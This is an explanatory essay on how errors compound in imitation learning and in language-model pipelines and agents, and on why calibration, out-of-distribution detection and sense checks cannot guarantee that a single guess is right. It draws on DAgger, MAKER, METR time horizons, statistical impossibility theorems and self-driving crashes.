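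The Tempe crash shows how a program can make it harder to recover from a wrong guess. Herzberg's earlier positions could have corrected a wrong label's effect on her predicted path, but the program discarded them each time it gave her a new label. The crash doesn't test either formula, because six seconds of one drive can't show how total error grows with the number of steps, and Uber's rules didn't imitate a driver.

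### Training on the system's own mistakes

Collecting more demonstrations doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a good driver seldom shows how to get back from the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues therefore propose a method called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
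4. Add these answers to the training data, train a new model on all of it, and repeat.

The model thus learns from the situations its own errors lead to. Ross and colleagues tested this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A model trained only on a person's driving did not improve with more laps, because most laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovery. According to the textbook chapter, such a model fell three or four times per lap. A model trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen.

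They saw a similar problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A model trained to copy it often got stuck right beside an obstacle, because the planner had never been in that position. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the model learned to get unstuck.

The gain was smaller in a test on handwritten words, in which a model reads one letter at a time and uses its guess about the previous letter as a clue. When the training data always contained the correct previous letter, the model read 83.6 percent of letters correctly. DAgger raised this to 85.5 percent. Ross and colleagues point out that the previous letter is only a small part of the input, and the image of the current letter stays the same whatever the model guessed before. An engineer can apply this by giving each step evidence that earlier guesses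 can't affect.

Later researchers dispute how often the quadratic growth occurs. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that copying demonstrations can keep the growth linear without asking the expert anything further. Their proof requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model that uses the same parameters at every step. The training must also use the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not worsen the model's relative performance.

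The proof also assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of plain copying did depend strongly on the length of the task, and those of DAgger less so. It suggests that the underlying cause is more the model's inability to represent what the expert does than a lack of examples. This would be a serious problem for rules like Uber's. A human driver remembers where a pedestrian was a second ago, and a program that discards this information couldn't match the driver however much training data it had.

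The growth can also be faster than quadratic when a program controls physical movement. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that errors can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps. The quadratic bound is based on how often an action is wrong, with a limited penalty for each step. But a robot's movement is nearly always slightly off, and in an unstable task that deviation can grow. If it doubled at every step, an error of 1 millimetre would exceed a metre after ten steps.

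Reacting to new observations does not guarantee recovery either. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced errors into the actions of systems trained by imitation. Letting a system replan from its new position often stopped the error from growing, but rarely made it shrink reliably. The paper recommends explicitly training systems to recover by exposing them to the deviations they will have to correct.

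Even DAgger can't make up for a lack of memory. The textbook chapter describes a small aircraft trained with this method that flew through a forest almost as well as a human pilot. It reacted only to what its camera currently showed, so it would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then fly sideways into the same tree while avoiding another.

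## Rules and long task chains around language models

Each of the four models in the invoice program needs its own training examples. A programmer can instead get the same guesses by asking a language model in plain English, for example "Is this an invoice? Answer yes or no." The program then *parses* the reply (picks out the part it needs) and branches on it with an ordinary rule. Because a new step takes only minutes to write, such programs easily grow into long chains in which the reply to one question becomes part of the next question.

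### A support ticket, step by step

In another invented example, an online shop's program uses a language model to handle customer messages. A customer writes: "My heater came two days late. It also trips the fuse, and last night the plug got hot and smelled odd." The program makes four requests to the model.

| Request | What the program keeps | What is missing from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | "Delivery" | The model's probabilities: 55 percent for "delivery", 40 percent for "safety" |
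| Rate your confidence in the label | 8 out of 10 | How often labels rated 8 turn out to be right |
| Summarise the message | "Heater arrived two days late" | The fuse and the hot plug |
| Write a note for next time | "Late delivery, voucher sent" | The customer's own words, and the fact that a model wrote the note |

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, including the 55 and 40 percent here, but the program receives only the word "delivery". A 40 percent chance of a fire hazard would easily justify a few minutes of a clerk's time. The confidence rating doesn't replace the lost probabilities, because the model generates it as more text and doesn't read it from them. The model can therefore give an 8 to a label that was only slightly more probable than the next one. The shop's rule sends only ratings below 7 to a person, so no one reviews this case.

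The third request includes the label, so the model summarises the message as a delivery complaint. Later rules read the summary instead of the message, and one of them sends a 5-euro voucher and closes the ticket. A week later the customer writes, "It's happened again. What are you going to do?" The program adds the stored note to this message, and the model reasonably takes "it" to mean another late delivery. The note keeps causing errors, as a stranger on the invoice program's list of trusted firms does.

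### Inside the model, across the system and into the organisation

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey how signs of uncertainty travel through such programs. They distinguish three levels by where something or somebody uses the sign:

- P1 is inside the model, within a single request. The 55 and 40 percent belong here.
- P2 is across the system, where another part of the program uses the sign to decide what to do next, such as trying again or calling a person.
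- P3 is beyond the system, where customers, managers or auditors use it.

In the shop, the probabilities never get from P1 to P2. The monthly report therefore counts one more delivery complaint and no safety complaint, and an auditor who opens the log finds "delivery, 8 out of 10", which looks like a careful record. Xia and colleagues point out that oversight at P3 cannot restore a signal that the program lost at P2.

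Their example shows a program that keeps the signal. An employee asks an assistant whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules for buying a laptop. The program searches the company's policies and finds passages about employees but little about contractors. It records this gap and can search again or hold the answer for a reviewer. If it replies, it warns that the policy coverage looks incomplete. When many questions about contractors end this way, a governance record shows the pattern, and the company can learn that its policy has a gap.

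Xia and colleagues also note that a signal can be good enough for one use but not another. The shop could use a rough score to decide which tickets staff read first, because a bad ranking only causes delay, but it needs a score with a dependable threshold to decide which tickets nobody reads. Their survey classifies these mechanisms but doesn't measure how often each causes a failure.

### The argument that long chains must fail

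If a model makes an error at each step with probability e, the chance that it completes n steps without any error is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

This is the product formula for independent guesses, applied to one model taking many steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used it in a 2023 talk, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Autoregressive* means that the model generates text one piece at a time, each based on the pieces before it. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of making no errors is 37 percent after 100 steps and about 0.004 percent after 1,000.

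Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The second model would look barely better on a test of single questions. Long chains are likely to fail because errors compound, but for the same reason, small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete.

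The argument assumes that the error rate stays constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from an error. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the result greatly. Suppose the average error rate is 1 percent, but all the errors fall in one run out of ten, where the model gets 10 percent of steps wrong. Then 90 percent of runs of 100 steps are perfect, compared with 37 percent if every step had an independent 1 percent chance of error.

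### Earlier errors make later ones more likely

Sinha and colleagues tested the first two premises with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes. Its average accuracy per turn must therefore have been at most about 95.5 percent, well below its accuracy at the start.

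A longer conversation could be harder because it contains more text or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong earlier total didn't itself count as an error. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone does harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

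Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse when it contained errors. Models that "think", or generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, did not get worse. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Removing the history also helped non-thinking models.

These results refute the premises that the ordinary models have a constant error rate and that their errors are independent. But self-conditioning can't explain why perfect runs are rare, because the history contains no errors to copy until the first one occurs. Self-conditioning determines how badly a run continues after that, much as a steering model drifts further off course once it has left the middle of the road.

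The tests also show how quickly the number of steps a model can complete has changed. Several large models without written reasoning could do no more than six additions in a single turn. GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. Newer models have since replaced both.

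*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measures several skills separately within one long task and finds that they fail differently, which a single error rate per step would hide. As the task went on, the model more often failed to recognise records it had already seen, while its errors in processing the current record stayed roughly level. It also kept a correct running total throughout, which is an unusually simple thing to remember. But when irrelevant text was inserted before each step, it failed to keep the total in every run. An office assistant that pastes old emails into each request might therefore lose count of something it would otherwise get right.

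### A million steps without an error

The third premise, that a chain can't recover, fails if the program catches errors before they reach the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

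Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move. Each request contains only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the reply gives the next move and the new position. The program repeats each request until one answer has three more votes than any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one and votes are independent, the chance that a lead of k votes selects the right answer is:

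1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ)

Suppose the error rate is one in 1,000, roughly the rate measured for short replies. Without voting, a perfect run of a million moves is practically impossible. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. In the actual run, MAKER used a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, and made no errors. The chance of a perfect run is still (1 − e)ⁿ, but voting makes e so small that even a million steps barely reduce it.

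The voting worked because the model's errors on this puzzle were mostly random. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sample moves twice, no move was wrong both times. But in Li and Hai's tests, voting among one model's repeated answers barely helped. If the shop's model mislabels the heater message as being about delivery, running it ten more times will probably produce ten more wrong labels.

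Voting on single moves, as MAKER did, also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on complete answers only slightly lengthened the tasks that models could complete. If a model completes 1,000 additions correctly one time in ten, most votes on the complete answer are wrong, whereas nearly all votes on a single addition are right.

MAKER also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Many programs that parse replies instead repair a malformed one to extract an answer, and so lose a sign of uncertainty that takes no extra work to collect. When Meyerson and colleagues compared the two methods, repairing replies led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and far more than chance would explain.

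*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives theoretical support for the general idea that splitting a task into small claims that check one another can keep errors near zero, even in a deep chain. But its model covers missing answers rather than confident wrong ones, so it excludes debates between language models. The puzzle also avoids this difficulty because, unlike with a support ticket, someone supplied a correct strategy, a few lines of text describe the whole situation, and each move has one right answer.

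### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

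Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fit a very simple rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is called a constant *hazard rate*. Under this rule, a model with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task, just as a radioactive substance loses half of what remains in every half-life. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that models were bad at recovering from mistakes.

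In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in a paper titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, and it implied that the hazard falls during a task for every model. But the hazard can also appear to fall if some tasks are harder than others, as Ord had warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of one half of the tasks and a 10 percent chance in each hour of the other half. It completes 70 percent of one-hour tasks and 53 percent of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 30 percent in the first hour to 24 percent in the second, although it is constant within each task.

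*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't rule out a constant or even a rising hazard within tasks, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task (53 percent in the example). If double successes are more common than that, the hazard rises within tasks.

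Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data and some evidence of a rising one. The evidence was clearest for five leading models in an older release of the data. In the newer release, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing. Even a clear result could mean that difficulty for models grows faster than the time people need. The analysis also rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, which Zhao reports checking personally. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute Ord's inference about poor recovery.

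Transcripts give more direct evidence of how models recover from mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed runs of a GPT-4 model with those of a newer one. The newer model adapted much better after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had failed. Models still struggled when the task gave them no clear feedback.

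### Sixteen hours at 50 percent, three hours at 80 percent

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success, but only about 3 hours at 80 percent. This gap of more than five to one is typical, since METR's original paper found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Both had been growing at almost the same rate. If they double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the original chart, the 80 percent horizon trails the 50 percent horizon by about eight to ten months.

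Even an 80 percent success rate is low for one step in a chain, because five such tasks in a row would all succeed only about a third of the time. Few businesses would accept that without a person checking the results. Nobody knows how long a task models can complete 99 percent of the time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes. With Hamilton's type of curve and a typical value for its shape, the 99 percent horizon would be under one minute. According to Ord, two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report this horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

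GPT-5's 50 percent horizon is about two and a quarter hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The chance of success therefore varies from task to task even near the horizon, and running a failed task again would often waste money.

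According to the page, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's existing tasks, so the figure for Mythos is a lower bound. Even the shorter horizons are rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no valid timing for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Such an error would shift both of Mythos's horizons together, so the ratio between them is probably more reliable than either horizon.

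On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying an MIT Technology Review report, writes that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

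Progress may also be slower on ordinary work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that models there could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the trend predicts. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to score them. The data come from one company, but his explanation fits METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

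### Fixed workflows and agents

The shop's program is a *fixed workflow*, because a programmer chose its steps in advance. An *agent* is a language model that chooses its own next step after receiving the result of the last one. Given the heater message, an agent might look up the product, find three other complaints about hot plugs and change the label.

In a workflow, the programmer can list the possible consequences of a wrong guess beforehand. The label "delivery" can lead to a voucher but never to a refund of 900 euros, and the shop can test each branch separately. However, the workflow rechecks the label only if somebody wrote a step for that. An agent can recheck it at any time, but it can also act on a wrong guess in ways that nobody tested, and its record of earlier steps may lead it to make more errors.

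MAKER starts each step of a workflow afresh. Its requests leave out the reasoning behind earlier moves, so confusion in one reply can't carry over to the next. This works only if the program can pick out what the next step needs. A program that looks for duplicate records, for instance, has to keep the earlier records. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, listing the codes that the model had already seen reduced but didn't eliminate its errors in recognising duplicates. A workflow can easily assign that step to ordinary code, which could compare the codes exactly.

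Other work can't be written as a fixed list of steps. METR's typical multi-hour task is repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent has a clear advantage here because it can run the system after each change and see whether the repair worked.

None of these experiments compares a workflow and an agent on the same realistic tasks with the same model, tools and budget, so they can't show which loses more to wrong guesses overall. They do suggest that an agent's freedom to change course helps most where errors become visible. Errors in the shop often stay hidden. A customer with a dangerous heater who receives a voucher for late delivery may stop writing, and a closed ticket looks the same to an agent whether its guess was right or wrong.

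## Why there is no general test of whether a guess makes sense

A clerk who read the message about the heater would see at once that "delivery" was the wrong label, because a hot plug matters more than a two-day delay. A program that could check any model's guesses this way, and stop the rules whenever a guess made no sense, would be useful. Engineers have several tests that sound similar, but each checks something narrower.

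### Five tests that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model reads the amount on each invoice and scores each reading. A reading can pass one test and fail another.

| Test | Question it answers | A case that passes but fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Is the score above the threshold? | 1,000 readings score 0.95, but only 800 are right. |
| Calibrated score | Are 95 percent of the readings scored 0.95 right? | They were last year. Today the first handwritten invoice arrives, and its reading also scores 0.95. |
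| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Does the invoice resemble the training examples? | A regular supplier sends an ordinary printed invoice, but the model reads 94,000 euros for a box of printer paper. |
| Sense check | Is the reading plausible given everything else known? | The model reads 49 euros for the paper, but the invoice says 94. |
| Verification | Is the reading right? | No further test: a clerk compares the reading with the invoice. |

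A guess can also fail a test and still be right. The model may read the handwritten invoice correctly, and the company may one day order 94,000 euros' worth of paper.

Verification is what the company wants, but a clerk who checks every amount might as well type it in. The other tests are cheaper substitutes. The argument that none of them works in general has four premises:

1. A score comes from the same learned features as the guess, so it can share the guess's mistake.
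2. Calibration is an average over cases like those measured. It guarantees nothing about a single case, or about any case after a distribution shift.
3. No method detects every unfamiliar input without assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like.
4. Hand-written sense checks cover only the absurdities that somebody foresaw.

Mathematicians have proved versions of the premises about calibration and unfamiliar inputs, while the other two premises describe how people build these systems. The argument rules out only a test that works for every model and every input, so a good test for a particular job could still exist.

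### What calibration error measures

Engineers often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort guesses into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its guesses that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (guesses in the bin / all guesses) × |share right − average score|

For 1,000 invented readings, the calculation looks like this:

| Scores in the bin | Readings | Average score | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of readings |
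|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.07, so the scores are too high by 7 percentage points on average. An engineer could correct this by replacing each score with the share of readings in its bin that were right. The ECE on these 1,000 readings would then be zero, but the model would still make the same mistakes.

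A model can also have an ECE of zero and still fail on every case in some group. In the top bin, 450 of the 500 readings are right. Suppose 40 of the 500 come from the supplier that uses decimal commas, and the model gets all 40 wrong. It then gets 450 of the other 460 right, or about 98 percent. The corrected score of 0.90 is accurate for the bin as a whole, but far too high for that supplier's readings and too low for the rest.

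Even a useless model can be perfectly calibrated. If 60 percent of documents come from known suppliers, a model that outputs "known, 0.6" for every document has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

### How a score shares the guess's mistake

A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, its *features*, and calculates both the label and the score from them. Training favours features that separate the known classes from each other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that a model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains something that separates the two.

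A small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features it computed for the two largely overlapped. A standard test of how far an input's features lie from those of the training pictures ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

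Tests based on the model's own uncertainty did poorly too. Li and colleagues ran them on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with thresholds that let 95 percent of familiar images through. On average, over 60 percent of unfamiliar images also passed. The tests can also reject a familiar photograph that shows several objects, because the model may be unsure which label to choose.

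The richer features of larger models helped but did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even with the features of the largest model they tried, its error was more than 5 percent on a difficult set. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse, mainly because there was no way to determine which features to use without examples of unfamiliar images. A model's features may therefore contain most of the information a detector needs, yet the resulting score may still be high for the wrong inputs.

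The same problem affects any check that receives only what the rules receive. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) proves that if a detector receives only a simplified description of each case, and a group of safe cases and a group of disastrous ones have identical descriptions, the detector must let through the same share of both. In the invoice program, a later rule that receives only four answers of "yes" cannot pay a genuine invoice and also stop a swindler's. Qian adds that knowing how common the disastrous cases are would not help, because it doesn't identify them.

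### No guarantee for a single case

Predictions can be accurate on average but bad for an identifiable group, as with the decimal commas. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who tells each patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. The doctor could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under the age of 25.

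A stricter guarantee would give every patient a range that has a 95 percent chance of being right for somebody with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that this is impossible in any useful sense. The result has these conditions:

- The outcome is a number, and the method predicts a range for it.
- The method learns from a limited number of cases, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new one.
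- The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, and for almost every input, meaning that the exceptions have a total probability of zero.

The predicted range must then have an infinite average length at almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly. The training data contain no other patient exactly like the new one, so the method can't rule out any outcome for this patient without an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes.

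Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement, so that the ranges must be right 95 percent of the time within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. This hardly helps. All the errors could fall in one such group, so a simple way to meet the requirement is to limit errors to 5 percent of a tenth, or 0.5 percent of all cases. Ranges that are right 99.5 percent of the time are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it must work for every distribution and no exact input has a positive probability.

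In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves a similar result for yes-or-no labels. The method gives an interval for the true probability of "yes", and the interval must contain that probability in, say, 90 percent of cases, whatever the distribution. If every label is a fair coin toss, Barber's formula implies that the intervals must have an average length of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much data there is. If the true probability is 1 percent for every input, the minimum average length is only 0.05, so the result is most restrictive when labels are uncertain. It again assumes that no exact input has a positive probability.

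These theorems still allow a method to guarantee its accuracy within groups that somebody chooses beforehand, such as men under 25. Barber and colleagues show that such a method can give useful ranges if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. The invoice company could expose the problem with decimal commas by measuring accuracy separately for each large supplier, but somebody would first have to suspect that suppliers differ. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes later work that looks for weaker guarantees, including a method that gets an approximate guarantee by assuming that the prediction errors follow a mixture of distributions.

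All these guarantees, including the one for the average, also require that there has been no distribution shift.

### Detecting the unfamiliar without knowing what it looks like

A company could try to stop unfamiliar inputs before the model labels them, but the detector learns only from familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this can work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection *learnable* if, as the number of familiar examples grows, the error approaches that of the best available detector for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

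If every pairing is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors give the same answers. The main obstacle is overlap, because the same input can then be either familiar or unfamiliar. But Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even without overlap, under three conditions:

- For each input, at least one of the available detectors would flag it.
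- The detectors have a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different ways they can divide up inputs. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this condition.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection is learnable. If familiar inputs have only finitely many possible distributions and the inputs lie within a bounded range, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can perform close to the best possible on both the familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. This condition is demanding, and they conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" (OOD means out-of-distribution).

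*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data does not guarantee that detection can be learned, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Some further assumptions do make detection possible.

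| Assumption, besides no overlap | Can a detector learn? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A gap of at least a fixed distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| The density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly | Yes |
| Familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes, but nobody can fix a sufficient number of examples in advance |

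Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard tests because the test images have convenient properties like these. A detector should catch a photograph of a cat because it is far from any invoice. But a forged invoice is close to the real one it was copied from, so the assumption of a gap fails in the case that matters most to the company.

Training a model with an extra class for "anything else" has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

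*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if a test reduces each input to one number, and different inputs can share that number, then the test cannot detect some changes in the distribution of inputs. For instance, suppose a test measures only the length of a document, and a supplier starts writing invoices of the same length in another language. If the test flagged 5 percent of the old invoices, it would flag 5 percent of the new ones.

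Updating a detector automatically doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the number of unusual scores doubles in a month. The threshold should rise if the familiar invoices have changed, but not if strange documents have arrived. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that if the scores look the same in both cases, no procedure can choose a different threshold for each without labels showing which inputs are familiar.

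### Sense checks that somebody has to write

The company can catch the 94,000-euro box of paper with a rule that stops any invoice for more than ten times the supplier's usual amount. That rule would miss an invoice dated 31 February, or one for cleaning an office that the company left last year. A clerk might notice either problem without having planned to check for it, but a program needs a separate check for each, and access to the relevant facts.

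Adding more checks also produces more false alarms. Suppose the company writes 50 checks, and each wrongly stops 0.2 percent of sound documents. If the false alarms are independent, the checks together stop about 9.5 percent of sound documents. The clerks may then start approving stopped documents without reviewing them carefully.

A language model could apply much broader knowledge than 50 rules, but its verdict would be another guess that somebody has to test.

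### Why misses leave no case file

Companies seldom hear about their misses, as with missed security flaws, so it is hard for them to learn from past mistakes which checks they need. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes a fraud model that receives out-of-date information about a customer. The transaction scores 0.62 and passes, but with the correct data it would have scored 0.85 and gone to review. The miss leaves only a log entry that looks exactly like a harmless transaction's, whereas a false alarm would usually leave a case file.

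Some false alarms also go undetected. The paper mentions people who lose welfare payments or gig work through an automated decision and have no accessible way to appeal. Nobody corrects these decisions, so they stay in the records as if they were right.

Missing feedback also makes calibration hard to measure, because calculating the ECE requires the share of right guesses in every bin. If clerks see only the documents the program stops, the company can calculate how many of the program's alarms are false but not how many bad invoices it pays. It can fill part of this gap by checking a random sample of automatic payments. If 3 percent of 2,000 such payments are wrong, a check of 200 would find about six, though it could miss rarer errors.

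Watching for changes in the data can catch some faults even when the outcomes are unknown. If a table stops updating, for example, a customer's recent activity may suddenly drop to zero. But according to the paper, simple monitors miss an error that leaves each statistic looking normal. Qian notes that detectors that learn from disasters face a related difficulty, because a well-run system passes dangerous cases to a person and so stops producing the examples the detector needs. Those examples have to come from older records, simulations or other people's failures.

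### Cummings and top-down reasoning

Mary Cummings, an engineer who has advised the US road-safety regulator, thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing data. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes *bottom-up* reasoning, which builds a picture of a scene from what the senses or sensors detect, from *top-down* reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what they miss. She argues that machine learning provides only bottom-up reasoning.

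A driver infers where a lane marking goes when snow covers part of it, and still recognises and stops at a stop sign partly hidden by leaves. A vision model may recognise neither, and if it misses the sign, a correct rule for stop signs never runs. Engineers often respond by collecting more pictures of half-hidden signs, but Cummings considers this impractical as a general solution because each new sensor or condition requires more data.

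Another of her examples is a driverless shuttle that met a lorry backing up slowly. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to make room, as a human driver would, but the shuttle had no rule for this and the two collided. The shuttle also couldn't drive in reverse, so a better interpretation of the situation would not by itself have let it back away.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings argues that the models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough for the situation. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn too, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The other car was going too fast to make that turn, and it hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars. A check comparing the car's speed with the sharpness of the turn could have rejected the prediction, but somebody would have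 had to think of that specific check in advance.

A second Cruise crash fits her argument less well. In March 2023 a robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, a model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. The software applied an expectation, but it was wrong. The captioning system that added a person to the picture of a teddy bear in glasses made a similar error. The claim that learned systems have no top-down reasoning therefore seems too strong. Her narrower claim, that they can't detect when an estimate is too poor to act on, is more plausible, and researchers can test it with measurements on language models.

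### What people, partial checks and abstention can do

People don't have a general test either. Cummings illustrates top-down reasoning with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which three notched circles and three V-shapes make most people see a white triangle that nobody drew. The ability that lets people recognize a partly hidden stop sign also produces this illusion. The principal at Kenwood High School relayed the false alarm about a bag of Doritos. It is therefore fair to judge a program by whether it catches enough errors for its job at an acceptable cost. People have an advantage when they can look for more information, for instance by phoning the supplier, but a programmer can build that step into a program too.

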